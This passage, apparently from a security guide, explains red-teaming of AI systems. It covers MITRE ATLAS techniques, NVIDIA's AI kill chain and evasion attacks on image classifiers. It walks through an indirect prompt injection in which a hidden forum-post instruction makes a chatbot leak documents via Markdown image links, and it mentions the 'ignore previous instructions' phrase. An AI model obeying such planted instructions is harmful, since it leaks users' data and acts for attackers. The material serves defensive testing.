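| Command and Control (AML.TA0014) | TA0011 | Send orders to the compromised system | Makes the assistant check a web page for new instructions |
| Exfiltration (AML.TA0010) | TA0010 | Take data out | Has the assistant email the file to an outside address |
| Impact (AML.TA0011) | TA0040 | Disrupt, manipulate or destroy | Triggers refunds until the retailer shuts the assistant down |

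When a report cites both ATLAS and ATT&CK, the "AML" prefix is needed to tell their identifiers apart. For example, AML.TA0005 is Execution in ATLAS, but TA0005 is the ATT&CK tactic that used to be Defense Evasion.

Few attacks would follow this order exactly, and many would skip most of the steps. A fraudster who only wants a refund only has to write to the assistant and persuade it to give one. The same technique can also serve different aims. An attacker may use a jailbreak to get past a model's guardrails (Defense Evasion), to use a forbidden tool (Privilege Escalation) or to turn an agent into a channel for commands (Command and Control). A red team therefore has to record the aim of each step as well as the technique.

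AI Model Access has no counterpart in ATT&CK because an attacker can reach a model without breaking into anything. Initial Access means a foothold in the victim's system, such as a compromised machine or a stolen account. A customer who emails the retailer's assistant has no such foothold but can send the model input and read its answers, which is enough for a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection.

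An attacker's degree of access determines which attacks are possible. ATLAS has separate techniques for reaching a model through a product (AML.T0047) and through an API (AML.T0040), the interface by which other programs send it requests. Another covers access to the physical place where a system collects its data (AML.T0041), such as the area in front of a camera. Full access (AML.T0044) allows white-box attacks. MITRE also points out that many applications use the same model through an API and share its weaknesses. An attacker could find a jailbreak by querying the provider's model before using it against the retailer.

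The other addition, AI Attack Staging, covers preparation for a particular target. The attacker uses their knowledge of the target, and whatever access they have to it, to tailor the attack. Resource Development is similar, but it covers acquiring things such as servers and accounts, which would be useful against any target.

Suppose the retailer also has a classifier that rejects fraudulent emails. The attacker sends it a large number of messages, notes which ones bounce, and uses the results to train a copy of the classifier on their own computer (Train Proxy via Replication, AML.T0005.001). Since they know everything about the copy, they can search for small changes to a fraudulent email that make the copy accept it (White-Box Optimization, AML.T0043.000). If the copy is close enough to the original, the altered email will probably fool the retailer's classifier too (Black-Box Transfer,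 AML.T0043.002). The attacker sends one test message to check (Verify Attack, AML.T0042).

The retailer can observe only the first and last of these steps. MITRE therefore warns that techniques the attacker performs offline are difficult to mitigate. A red team that uses them should report how many queries it sent and when, because defenders can notice the attack only through those queries.

### The split of Defense Evasion

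ATLAS takes most of its tactics from ATT&CK, so a change in ATT&CK can leave it out of date. The April 2026 release of ATT&CK replaced Defense Evasion with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. In July, ATLAS still listed Defense Evasion with a reference to TA0005, and MITRE had last edited the entry in April 2025. According to SCYTHE, a security vendor, ATT&CK gave the number TA0005 to Stealth and a new number, TA0112, to Defense Impairment. The link from ATLAS therefore leads to Stealth.

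This does little harm in most cases, since ATLAS defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors, which is a form of stealth. The link is misleading if the red team disables a defence, such as the assistant's content filter, because the team has then impaired the defence rather than hidden from it. Its report should then refer to TA0112 directly. Jailbreaks fit neither ATT&CK tactic well, as they need not hide the attacker and they leave the safety training in place for the next user.

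### The record for LLM Prompt Injection

Each technique has a record with a fixed set of fields. MITRE created the record for LLM Prompt Injection (identifier AML.T0051) in October 2023 and last changed it in May 2026. According to its description, an injection may be the attacker's first foothold, and its effects can last for the rest of a session.

The technique has three sub-techniques, which differ in how the prompt reaches the model. Each has its own record, which gives its platforms (the kinds of system it applies to) and its maturity (the level of evidence that it has been used).

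| Record | How the attack arrives | Platforms | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Any of the routes below | Generative AI, agentic AI | Realized |
| Direct (AML.T0051.000) | The attacker enters it as a user | Generative AI, agentic AI | Realized |
| Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | The model takes it in from another source, such as a website or database | Generative AI, agentic AI | Demonstrated |
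| Triggered (AML.T0051.002) | A user's action or an event in the victim's system sets it off | Agentic AI | Demonstrated |

The triggered kind matters because some agents start work without a prompt from a person. An attacker might place instructions in a returns form, knowing that the retailer's agent processes these forms at midnight. The instructions do nothing until then, so a tester who checks for an effect straight away will conclude that the attack failed. The team has to find out which events activate the agent, then wait for one or get permission to cause one.

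ATLAS has four platforms: predictive AI (systems such as classifiers), generative AI, agentic AI and enterprise, which covers techniques that involve ordinary company systems and online services. Many enterprise techniques refer to an ATT&CK technique. For example, phishing (AML.T0052) refers to T1566, while prompt injection has no ATT&CK reference.

Technique pages link to separate entries for mitigations and case studies. MITRE (2023) describes mitigations as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent an attack from succeeding. They are therefore a starting point for a recommendation, and the red team still has to work out what its client should change. For example, if the retailer's assistant can grant refunds, advice to limit an agent's permissions is useful only once someone has set a maximum refund and decided who may approve a larger one.

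A case study divides an attack into steps and assigns a technique to each. The technique pages list these steps as examples. A reader can start with prompt injection and find attacks that included it, or start with an attack and see what came before and after the injection. AML.CS0051, part of an investigation of the OpenClaw agent, includes indirect prompt injection. MITRE (2026) reports that the attacker used the injection to make the agent run a script, which then added further instructions to future system prompts.

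ATLAS separates prompt injection from jailbreaking less clearly than the definitions used here. LLM Jailbreak has its own record (AML.T0054), but one strategy it lists is telling the model to ignore previous instructions, which is also the standard example of prompt injection. The record also includes changes to a model's weights. Direct injection includes attempts to generate harmful content. Two testers could easily file the same finding under different numbers. The simplest remedy is to state in the report whether the attack overrode the developer's instructions or the model's safety training, and to cite both techniques if it overrode both.

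### Maturity levels and the test plan

MITRE introduced the maturity field in September 2025. It has three levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting. An example is Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000), in which the attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) is at this level.
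- **Realized:** a real adversary has used the technique in an incident that targeted an AI-enabled system. Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), which means hiding malicious code in a model file, is at this level.

The levels measure evidence, so a low level does not mean that an attack is difficult or harmless. Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000), for example, is rated only Feasible, though anyone with a simple script can send a service enough requests to raise its owner's costs.

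Some ratings are also hard to understand. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) is rated Feasible, but its references include reports of real frauds, among them one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Perhaps MITRE did not count these because the criminals deceived people rather than an AI system, or the rating is out of date. A red team should read a technique's record before relying on its rating.

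Filtering by platform and maturity can shorten a test plan considerably. The July 2026 release has 95 techniques and sub-techniques from AML.T0000 to AML.T0053. Of these, 59 apply to agentic AI, including everything that applies to generative AI. Another eight apply only to predictive AI, and 28 only to enterprise systems. Of the 59 agentic entries, 29 are Realized, 20 are Demonstrated and 10 are Feasible. A team that tests an agent and wants only attacks that real adversaries have used would have 29 of the 95 entries to consider. The proportions may differ in the rest of the catalogue, which contains many of the newer agent techniques.

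The 29 entries are not 29 separate tests, because a technique and its sub-techniques count separately, and some entries describe the attacker's preparations or the resulting harm, such as financial loss.

For the retailer, however, this filter would remove the most important test, which is hiding an instruction in a supplier's manual to obtain a refund. That attack depends on indirect prompt injection and on AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), in which an attacker gets an agent to use its tools on the attacker's behalf. Both are only Demonstrated. The parent record for prompt injection would remain because it is Realized, so a hurried planner might not notice that the indirect kind was missing. The filter would also remove Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) and Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), which are Realized but belong to the enterprise platform.

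It is safer to use maturity to order the tests. If its scope does not include a classifier, the retailer's team could drop the eight predictive entries and keep the agentic and enterprise ones. That leaves 87 entries. The team would start with the 42 Realized entries and continue with the 31 Demonstrated ones. It would try the 14 Feasible ones last, if time allowed, but would test one earlier if it threatened something the retailer particularly valued.

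### Contributors, evidence and releases

Much of the recent growth came from Secure AI, a programme of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded non-profit research centre. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for their contributions. Five are banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, and several others are security firms, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Microsoft is also among the 16, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not. Outsiders can also propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and the programme has made it easier to submit them.

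In 2023, MITRE said that ATLAS was based on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. The Feasible maturity level is broader than that description because it includes laboratory results. ATT&CK is stricter because it rests on real-world observations. An ATLAS number in a report therefore does not mean that any criminal has used the technique, so the report should also give the maturity level.

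Victims are often reluctant to disclose attacks. In 2024, Secure AI launched an AI Incident Sharing scheme, which Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, describes as a way to characterise attacks and failures and share the information anonymously. Anonymity should encourage companies to report incidents, but it also makes their accounts harder for outsiders to check.

Commercial interests also affect what gets into the catalogue. Zenity says that it and MITRE adapted techniques from its AI Agents Attack Matrix, which draws on the company's research and other published work. A firm that specialises in agent security has an obvious reason to want attacks on agents listed. The attacks may be real, but the number of entries on a subject partly reflects who submitted them, so it is a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

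MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly, listing 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025 with gaps of up to seven months. Cunningham and Dotter report that the team has since moved to monthly releases. The July 2026 version added a sub-technique called Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). Some model files contain a template that arranges the system prompt and the user's message before the model reads them. An attacker who changes the template can add hidden instructions without altering the model's weights, so a buyer who compares only the weights with the original will miss the change.

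ATLAS has monthly releases, so a long engagement may begin under one version and end under another. Names can also change, as when LLM Plugin Compromise became AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025. The team should choose a version when it writes the plan, keep to it in the report, and mention any later entry that affects a finding.

### Playbooks for attack emulation

A catalogue entry describes what an attacker did, but usually not how to repeat it safely in a test. MITRE has tried to address this through attack emulation, in which defenders reproduce a known adversary's steps on their own system. Caldera is its tool for doing this on ordinary networks. According to MITRE, the ATLAS team released two Caldera plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, in early 2023. The plugins added profiles of adversaries that target AI systems and ready-made versions of some ATLAS techniques.

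More recent work deals with language models. Sundar announced a plan for structured playbooks in May 2025. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported that Secure AI had helped produce guidance, best practices and playbook structures. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code lets the user choose which model to attack and uses Ansible, a program that sets up computers automatically from written instructions.

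In May 2026 this code was not yet public. Cunningham and Dotter said that a GitHub release was planned, along with new plugins to connect the code to Caldera, and that the work would continue in the 2026 programme. The Caldera plugins that MITRE had already released dated from 2023, before ATLAS had an entry for prompt injection.

Playbooks would be most useful after a repair. The retailer could run the same scenario many times before and after changing its assistant, or compare two models before buying one. But a playbook, like a benchmark, does not change, so a human tester should still try to bypass the repair.

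### Attacks that are not yet in the catalogue

ATLAS lists known attacks, so it will always lag behind new ones. MITRE created the record for prompt injection in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's public release. A red team that planned its tests only from ATLAS in summer 2023 would have found no entry for prompt injection, which is now one of the main attacks on language models.

MITRE has responded by working faster. Cunningham and Dotter say that Secure AI helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format for investigating a major incident and publishing defensive advice soon after it happens. They do not name the report, but the February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw fits the description. MITRE calls that work "rapid investigations" of incidents that security researchers had reported. Sundar (2026) says in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest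 Techniques* that the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and identified techniques that attackers rely on.

This shortens the delay between a public incident and an entry in the catalogue. It doesn't help with an attack that nobody has noticed or reported, and a rapid report may rely on an account that later proves incomplete. The Feasible level is in some ways a better answer to the objection, because it lets MITRE list an attack that has worked only in a laboratory, so defenders can prepare before criminals use it.

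Even so, some attacks will have no ATLAS entry, and a team that spends its whole engagement testing listed techniques will not find them. The retailer's rules could reserve a few days for testers to pursue whatever looked odd during the planned tests. If they find a new attack, they can describe the mechanism in plain words, cite the nearest ATLAS technique and explain how the attack differs from it. With the retailer's permission, they can submit it to MITRE as a case study.

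## NVIDIA's AI kill chain: data theft from a document-search chatbot

A catalogue such as ATLAS lists what attackers can do, but defenders also want to know where an attack could fail. A kill chain helps show this by dividing an attack into stages. The best-known one for computer networks is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the American defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. The term comes from the US military, which divides an attack on a target into six steps and calls them a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the rest. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin apply the idea to computer intruders in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, which describes seven phases that intruders have to get through. They research the target (reconnaissance), build malicious code into an ordinary-looking file (weaponization), send it (delivery), trigger it (exploitation), install a back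 door (installation), open a channel for remote orders (command and control) and finally take what they came for (actions on objectives).

Hutchins and colleagues argue that one working defence in any phase stops the intrusion. In their example, an adversary returns after three months with a new file and a new delivery method but reuses an old exploit, and the attempt fails because at least one defence still works. They also want defenders who catch an intruder late to work back through the earlier phases, all of which must have succeeded, because a company that never finds out how the malicious file arrived cannot block the next one.

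### The five stages and the loop

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published in September 2025, adapts this idea to AI applications. Its chain has five stages (recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact) and a loop called iterate/pivot. A month earlier, Lynch and Harang (2025), two members of the company's security staff, had presented a simpler version at the Black Hat security conference in *From Prompts to Pwns*. In that version, untrusted input enters a system, it is processed by something that an adversary can manipulate, and the result goes to a tool. Those steps roughly match poison, hijack and impact. The September version adds the attacker's preparation and what the attacker can do after the first success.

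| Stage | Attacker's question | Usual methods | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon | How can my data reach the model, and what can the model do? | Probing the application, provoking errors, reading its documentation | Restrict access; remove revealing details from errors and answers; watch for probing |
| Poison | Where can I put text or files that the model will process? | Direct or indirect prompt injection, tainted training data, altered images or audio | Clean or rephrase all inputs, internal ones included; control what the application takes in |
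| Hijack | What can I make the model do? | Forced tool calls, private data encoded in the output, false answers | Separate untrusted from sensitive data; check tool calls against the user's request; inspect outputs |
| Persist | How can I keep my influence? | Text left in the session, the user's memory, a shared store or an agent's plan | Clean data before saving it; let users delete memories; record where data came from |
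| Iterate/pivot | How can I extend my control? | Poisoning more sources, replacing an agent's goals, making it fetch new orders | Limit tools; keep checking the agent's plan; require approval when its scope changes |
| Impact | What can the output do outside the model? | Changed files, payments, leaked data, messages in the user's name | Narrow the tools; require approval for sensitive actions; strip links and scripts |

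NVIDIA spells out the attacker's questions only for recon. The others in the table follow from the aim it gives for each stage.

NVIDIA presents the kill chain as a way to analyse how attacks unfold and decide where to put defences. The kill chain does not include a test procedure, success criterion, severity scale or report template, so a red team that uses its stages to plan an engagement has to supply these itself.

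### How a forum post gets into another user's answer

NVIDIA's worked example is a simple RAG application. Its document store holds valuable internal information behind access controls, but the application also collects comments from a developer forum where outsiders can post.

The application uses three models. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a vector database stores these lists. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts the question in the same way, and the database returns the passages with the most similar numbers. A reranking model then sorts them by relevance. The software sends the question and the top-ranked passages to a large language model, which writes the answer.

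The developer thinks of those passages as reference material, but the language model receives them in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, so it may carry out any sentence in them that is worded as an instruction. For an indirect prompt injection, the attacker therefore only needs to write something that the application will later retrieve. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), in which university researchers from Israel, the US and Canada propose a rival to NVIDIA's kill chain, points out that one poisoned document can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

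Access controls do not help much here. They stop the attacker from reading the internal documents, but when a user who is allowed to read them asks a question, the application gives them to the model. The planted instruction then acts on whatever the application has fetched for that user. Lynch and Harang draw a design rule from this: "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it".

### What to test at each stage, and what to keep

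At the recon stage of NVIDIA's example, the attacker reads the user documentation, provokes error messages and tries out different kinds of content. They learn that the database holds valuable documents, that forum comments are added to it too, and that they can change the web page's styling, which may offer a way to get data out. They also learn that the application does not remove certain invisible characters. A language model can read these characters but most programs do not display them, so an attacker can hide text in a post that looks harmless, which security researchers call ASCII smuggling.

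A red team would try to learn the same things from an ordinary outsider's account, before the client explains anything. It should keep dated records of its queries and the responses, and list what it failed to find out, because the client also needs to know which details are well protected. Afterwards it can ask the blue team whether anyone noticed the probing.

The attacker then writes a forum post with a hidden instruction, and an automatic process copies the post into the database. NVIDIA recommends cleaning forum text before it enters the database, filtering out invisible characters and running a program that detects injections. A careful team would start with a harmless post containing a unique nonsense word, to find out whether forum posts reach the database and how long that takes. It could then hide the same word in invisible characters to see whether a filter removes them. The evidence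 is the original post, the time of posting and the passage as the database stores it. The client usually has to supply the stored passage, and without it the team cannot tell whether a filter worked or the application never collected the post. If other people use the system, the team should run this test on a copy of it, or agree beforehand what happens if a real user retrieves the post.

The hijack happens when another user asks about the topic of the post. The database returns the post together with internal documents, and the model follows the hidden instruction by encoding the documents in its answer. The red team can reproduce this safely by filling a test database with invented confidential documents and asking about the topic from a second account.

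The attack succeeds only if the database returns the post and the model follows the post's instructions. Suppose the post appears among the retrieved passages in 10 of 20 attempts, and the model follows it in 4 of those 10. The attack then succeeds in 20% of attempts (0.5 × 0.4). Stricter control of the forum feed would lower the first rate (0.5), while a more resistant model would lower the second (0.4). The team therefore needs the retrieved passages, the full input, the model version and the answer from every attempt, including the failures.

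Testers can measure the second rate separately with a method from later NVIDIA research. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes Agent Red Teaming via Probes, in which testers insert hostile content at a chosen point in the workflow and observe how it moves through the system. For each scenario, they define the attack's objective, the injection point, the points where they will evaluate the effect, and the metric. In the document-search example, testers could put the post directly into the model's input instead of relying on the database to retrieve it. They would then measure a success rate of about 40%, but should not report that as the rate an outsider could achieve.

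NVIDIA's main defence against the hijack is to process forum text and internal documents in two separate calls to the language model, so that the call that reads the poisoned post has no private documents to leak. This is more dependable than detecting the hidden instruction, because it works even if the model follows the instruction. However, Brodt and colleagues judge that defences of this kind greatly restrict what an application can do and require a redesign. The application also has to combine the two answers. If it gives both to another language model, the hidden instruction may come along with the forum answer, so a red team should test that step too.

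Persistence requires no further work from the attacker, because a copy of the post stays in the database and any related question can retrieve it again. The team should repeat the question in new sessions and from different accounts, then delete the forum post and check whether the copy in the database disappears. NVIDIA recommends logging the sources behind each answer, which would let the defenders trace a leak back to the post, as Hutchins and colleagues advise. The team also needs the identifiers of its own stored passages so it can prove it removed them.

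The theft takes place in the victim's browser. The application displays answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which can include images. A browser normally loads an image as soon as a page contains its address. If the model writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes the encoded documents, the browser sends the documents to the attacker when it requests the image, without the victim clicking on anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published this trick in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's red team reported in October 2025 that it was still finding applications that allowed it.

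A developer can break this stage by removing all web addresses from the model's output or by setting a content security policy, which limits the sites the browser may contact. For links that users click, NVIDIA recommends showing the full address first.

The red team's best evidence is a request that reaches its own server carrying a canary token, a unique string the team planted in an invented document. The token's arrival proves that data left the system, and no real record is exposed. Brodt and colleagues classify canary tokens as remediation because they reveal a theft only after someone has accessed the data, but that is not a drawback in a test. If the browser blocks the request, the team should report that the hijack succeeded and the theft failed. The client then knows that the policy worked, but that the model would leak the documents if someone relaxed the policy.

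### Levels of autonomy

The attack never enters the iterate/pivot loop because the chatbot always performs the same steps in the same order. NVIDIA calls the chatbot a "Level 1" application on a scale the company introduced in February 2025. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* defines the levels by how much the model decides after a single user request.

| Level | What a request sets off | Can a tester list all the paths? | Recommended controls |
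|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One call to one model | Yes, there is only one | Ordinary security for the interface |
| 1 | Several calls in a fixed order | Yes, in advance | Trace the data by hand; reorder steps to keep untrusted data away from sensitive tools |
| 2 | Calls that the model can choose between at fixed points | Yes, but the one taken is known only at run time | Examine risky paths; isolate or clean the data; consider human approval |
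| 3 | Calls that the model chooses freely, including when to stop | No, because the steps can loop | Clean untrusted data; trace where it goes; consider human approval |

RAG systems can fall at different levels of the scale. NVIDIA gives a company document-search system as an example of Level 2, where the model can decide whether and how to call a tool. The chatbot in the kill-chain example has no such choice. A red team should therefore read the program or watch it run before assigning a level, because a product's name is not enough to determine it.

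The loops greatly increase the number of possible tool-call sequences to test. A Level 1 system has only one, whereas an agent that can choose among three tools at each of ten steps has 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Suppose the chatbot became a Level 3 agent that could search repeatedly, edit shared documents and read web pages. The hidden instruction could then make the agent copy it into other documents, where it could reach users who never ask about the original topic. The instruction could also replace the agent's goal with the attacker's, or make the agent check a web page for new instructions before each step. The red team would have to record every tool call and every change to stored data, since the final answer might look normal. It would also need a step limit and a reliable way to stop the agent.

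For such systems, NVIDIA recommends taint tracing. Once a task has received untrusted data, the software marks the task as tainted, then either blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to authorise them again. At Levels 1 and 2, a developer can work out beforehand which steps the data will affect. At Level 3, the data can reach almost any later step, so an agent that reads web pages will need approval for most of what it does. NVIDIA's red team warned in January 2026 that users may then approve requests without reading them. A tester can check for this by including one harmful request among many routine ones and recording whether the user approves it.

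A higher level does not by itself mean a higher risk. In its early assessments, NVIDIA found that most of the risk came from the tools, and that an agent without sensitive tools could do little worse than misinform people. Developers can easily overlook a sensitive tool, as the document-search chatbot shows. An attacker could steal documents through it because its web page loaded images from any address, even though the chatbot could not send email or make payments.

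The levels also describe only what happens within one request, so an attack can spread without a Level 3 agent. Brodt and colleagues cite Morris II as an example, a self-copying email of the kind that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The email needs a way to pass from one assistant to another, but no assistant has to plan its own work.

### Which defences have held up

The kill chain lists many defences but not how well each one works. Later work by the same red team gives a better idea of their effectiveness. The team does not appear to have revised the kill chain itself, as none of the nine posts listed on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page between its publication and the end of July 2026 has a title that suggests a revision.

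The most recent, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, draws on six months of assessments. The agents the team exploited usually had at least one of four problems: anyone could use them, their tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted their outgoing network connections, or they could read passwords and access keys in plain text. The team routinely got past instructions telling a model to behave safely, and past second models that checked its inputs or outputs. Sometimes a tester only had to claim to be an administrator debugging the system. In other cases the team led the agent towards a forbidden action over many harmless-looking messages, or asked it to install an ordinary-looking software package that ran malicious code during installation.

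NVIDIA concludes that the important controls have to be outside the model, where no prompt can change them. This is a reason to rely on separating data and restricting tools rather than on some of the other defences in its kill chain, such as training the model to resist injections. Even a good external control may block only one way of leaking data. When network restrictions stopped agents from sending secrets out directly, the team often got them to reveal the secrets in the chat. In the document-search example, blocking outside images would not stop a user from getting a document they should not see by asking the chatbot for it.

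NVIDIA is reporting on its own work, and it does not say how many agents it tested or how often each method succeeded. It also recommends some of its own products, including a sandbox for running agents. The general conclusion is still plausible because a network rule does not depend on how a model interprets a sentence.

Silverfort's *The identity layer missing from the AI kill chain* praises the kill chain's structure but criticizes it for neglecting identity, meaning whose permissions an AI system uses. Silverfort sells identity security, so it has an interest in finding this gap. The kill chain does mention access control and narrow permissions, but it has no stage for using someone else's permissions, although the theft in the example depends on this. NVIDIA's later assessments give the criticism some support. The team's most common finding was a lack of access control, and anyone on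 the internal network could use several agents that held one employee's credentials. A red team should therefore record at every stage whose permissions the application is using.

### Where the stages fit badly

The order of the stages can be misleading because, in the document-search example, persistence begins as soon as the post enters the database, before any user has asked a question or the model has done anything wrong. Reporting persistence as a separate achievement by the attacker would therefore be misleading. Brodt and colleagues distinguish text in a document store, which becomes active only when a question retrieves it, from text in an assistant's long-term memory, which enters every later conversation. A report that says only "persistence achieved" omits how often the attack will recur.

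A single document can also cover several stages. The forum post contains everything the attack needs, so the attacker does nothing more after posting it. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* describes a similar attack on a programmer's AI assistant. The assistant opened a planted bug report, followed the instructions in it, read a file of secrets and sent them to the attacker, all without the programmer's approval. Pillar, which sells AI security, argues that reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery can merge in a single prompt or file, and proposes a shorter chain that runs from initial access through execution to a cascade of tool calls. Defenders may have no time to react between stages, so the controls have to be in place before the assistant opens the file.

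Brodt and colleagues divide the attack differently, into seven stages. They treat jailbreaking as a separate stage and place reconnaissance after the attacker has gained access, because the planted prompt can make the model report which files and tools are available. NVIDIA's advice on reconnaissance, such as restricting access and cleaning up error messages, would do little against this kind. Brodt and colleagues found no defence specifically for it.

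They also compared their model with 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. No attack went through more than five of the seven stages, and only two used prompts to keep sending new orders to a compromised assistant. None of the three attacks from 2023 had more than three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 had at least four. The cases are selected prominent ones, and many were demonstrations by researchers, so the trend may partly reflect researchers attempting more elaborate attacks. But the comparison suggests that a red team shouldn't treat an attack as incomplete because it skipped a stage. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time.

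Some attacks hardly fit a kill chain. A thief can copy a model's weights from an unprotected server without poisoning or hijacking anything. Someone who extracts a model's behaviour by sending it thousands of ordinary questions goes almost directly from recon to impact. And when a chatbot harms an ordinary user, there may be no attacker whose steps the team could trace.

NVIDIA's red team has a separate assessment framework for these cases. It covers reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities (including extraction and evasion), and harm and abuse. Like the kill chain, it organises the work without prescribing a procedure. A red team could use the framework to decide what to examine, and use the kill chain for findings in which an attacker's content passes through a model and causes damage elsewhere.

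## Image classifiers, face recognition and tampered models: exercises recorded in ATLAS

ATLAS has case studies of evasion, extraction and model theft, which fit poorly into a kill chain built around prompts. Many of the earliest date from 2019 to 2021, before ATLAS covered generative AI. MITRE labels each case study an exercise or an incident, and most of the early ones are exercises by researchers.

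### Microsoft's exercise against an Azure service

In 2020, Microsoft's AI red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. MITRE lists eight steps for this case (AML.CS0010). In the table, a step counts as ordinary intrusion if a team would do much the same to steal a customer database.

| Step | What the team did | Tactic | Technique | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
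| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance | AML.T0000 | Ordinary intrusion |
| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Initial Access | AML.T0012 | Ordinary intrusion |
| 3 | Found the model file and the necessary training data | Collection | AML.T0035 | Ordinary intrusion |
| 4 | Copied both out of the network | Exfiltration | AML.T0025 | Ordinary intrusion |
| 5 | Used them offline to craft inputs that the model would misjudge | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0043.000 | Attack on the model |
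| 6 | Reached the live model through an exposed API | AI Model Access | AML.T0040 | Attack on the model |
| 7 | Submitted the inputs to check that they worked | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0042 | Attack on the model |
| 8 | Sent them again as the actual attack and achieved its goals | Impact | AML.T0015 | Attack on the model |

The first four steps turned a black-box target into a white-box one. Once the team had the model and its training data, it could prepare the attack on its own computers, where the service's defenders could not see it. By the time the team queried the live model, it had inputs it expected to work.

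The exercise supports Sinha and colleagues' case for testing the whole system, because the intrusion made the attack on the model easier. However, the security gaps and the model's errors need separate fixes. Better control of accounts and files would make the attack take more time and effort, but the model would still misjudge the same inputs.

MITRE's brief account omits the kind of input, the number of attempts and how wrong answers disrupted the service, so readers cannot judge how difficult the last four steps were.

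### MITRE's attack on a face-identification service

In another exercise from 2020 (AML.CS0012), MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face identification service. The team wanted a targeted misclassification, which means a particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. MITRE lists ten steps in the attack.

| Step | What the team did | Tactic | Technique | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance | AML.T0000 | Ordinary intrusion |
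| 2 | Got into the service through a valid account | Initial Access | AML.T0012 | Ordinary intrusion |
| 3 | Reached the model through its API | AI Model Access | AML.T0040 | Attack on the model |
| 4 | Queried the model to learn which people it could identify | Discovery | AML.T0013 | Attack on the model |
| 5 | Acquired similar data from open sources | Resource Development | AML.T0002.000 | Attack on the model |
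| 6 | Trained a proxy model on that data | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0005 | Attack on the model |
| 7 | Used the proxy to design a visual pattern | AI Attack Staging | AML.T0043.000 | Attack on the model |
| 8 | Printed the pattern as a patch | Resource Development | AML.T0008.003 | Attack on the model |
| 9 | Placed the patch in the physical environment | AI Model Access | AML.T0041 | Attack on the model |
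| 10 | Made the service misidentify people as planned | Impact | AML.T0015 | Attack on the model |

Here the team built a substitute from public data and never obtained the model itself, so stricter control of the company's files would not have stopped the team. The company had few chances to notice anything before the end, because it could see the account and the queries in steps 3 and 4 but not the training, the design work or the printing.

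In its summary of this case, MITRE also mentions executing code through an API, but it lists none of the ten steps under the Execution tactic. A red team that cites an ATLAS case as a precedent should therefore check the steps as well as the summary.

### How evasion works

Both exercises end in evasion. Write x for the original input, such as an image, and f(x) for the model's answer. The attacker looks for a small change d such that

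‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the largest size the attacker allows. In a targeted attack, the second condition becomes f(x + d) = t, where t is the answer the attacker wants. Researchers often measure d by the largest change to any single pixel, because a small limit on that change keeps the picture looking the same. Other measures count the altered pixels. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists one method that changes a single pixel.

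A simple example shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the retailer uses a classifier to check customers' photographs of damaged goods. Each photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and a fixed constant, and accepts the claim if the total is above 0.

A fraudster's photograph of an undamaged kettle scores −0.8. The fraudster brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so the changes to all 10,000 pixels together add 1. The photograph now scores 0.2 and the classifier accepts it, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness scale.

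Modern image models are not simple sums, but anyone who has the model can calculate how its output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, which Foundjem and colleagues also list, uses this calculation directly:

d = e · sign(∇L)

L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ∇L, the gradient, shows which direction to move each pixel to increase the error. The method uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every pixel moves by the full amount e, as in the kettle example. An iterative version takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each.

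The face-identification team needed a pattern that would still work when captured by a camera. An exact change of 1% in each pixel is lost when the angle or lighting changes, so the team used expectation over transformation, in which the attacker simulates many versions of the scene (rotated, darker, further away) and chooses the pattern that works best on average. A patch may be bright and obvious, so the attacker limits the area it covers instead of the change to each pixel.

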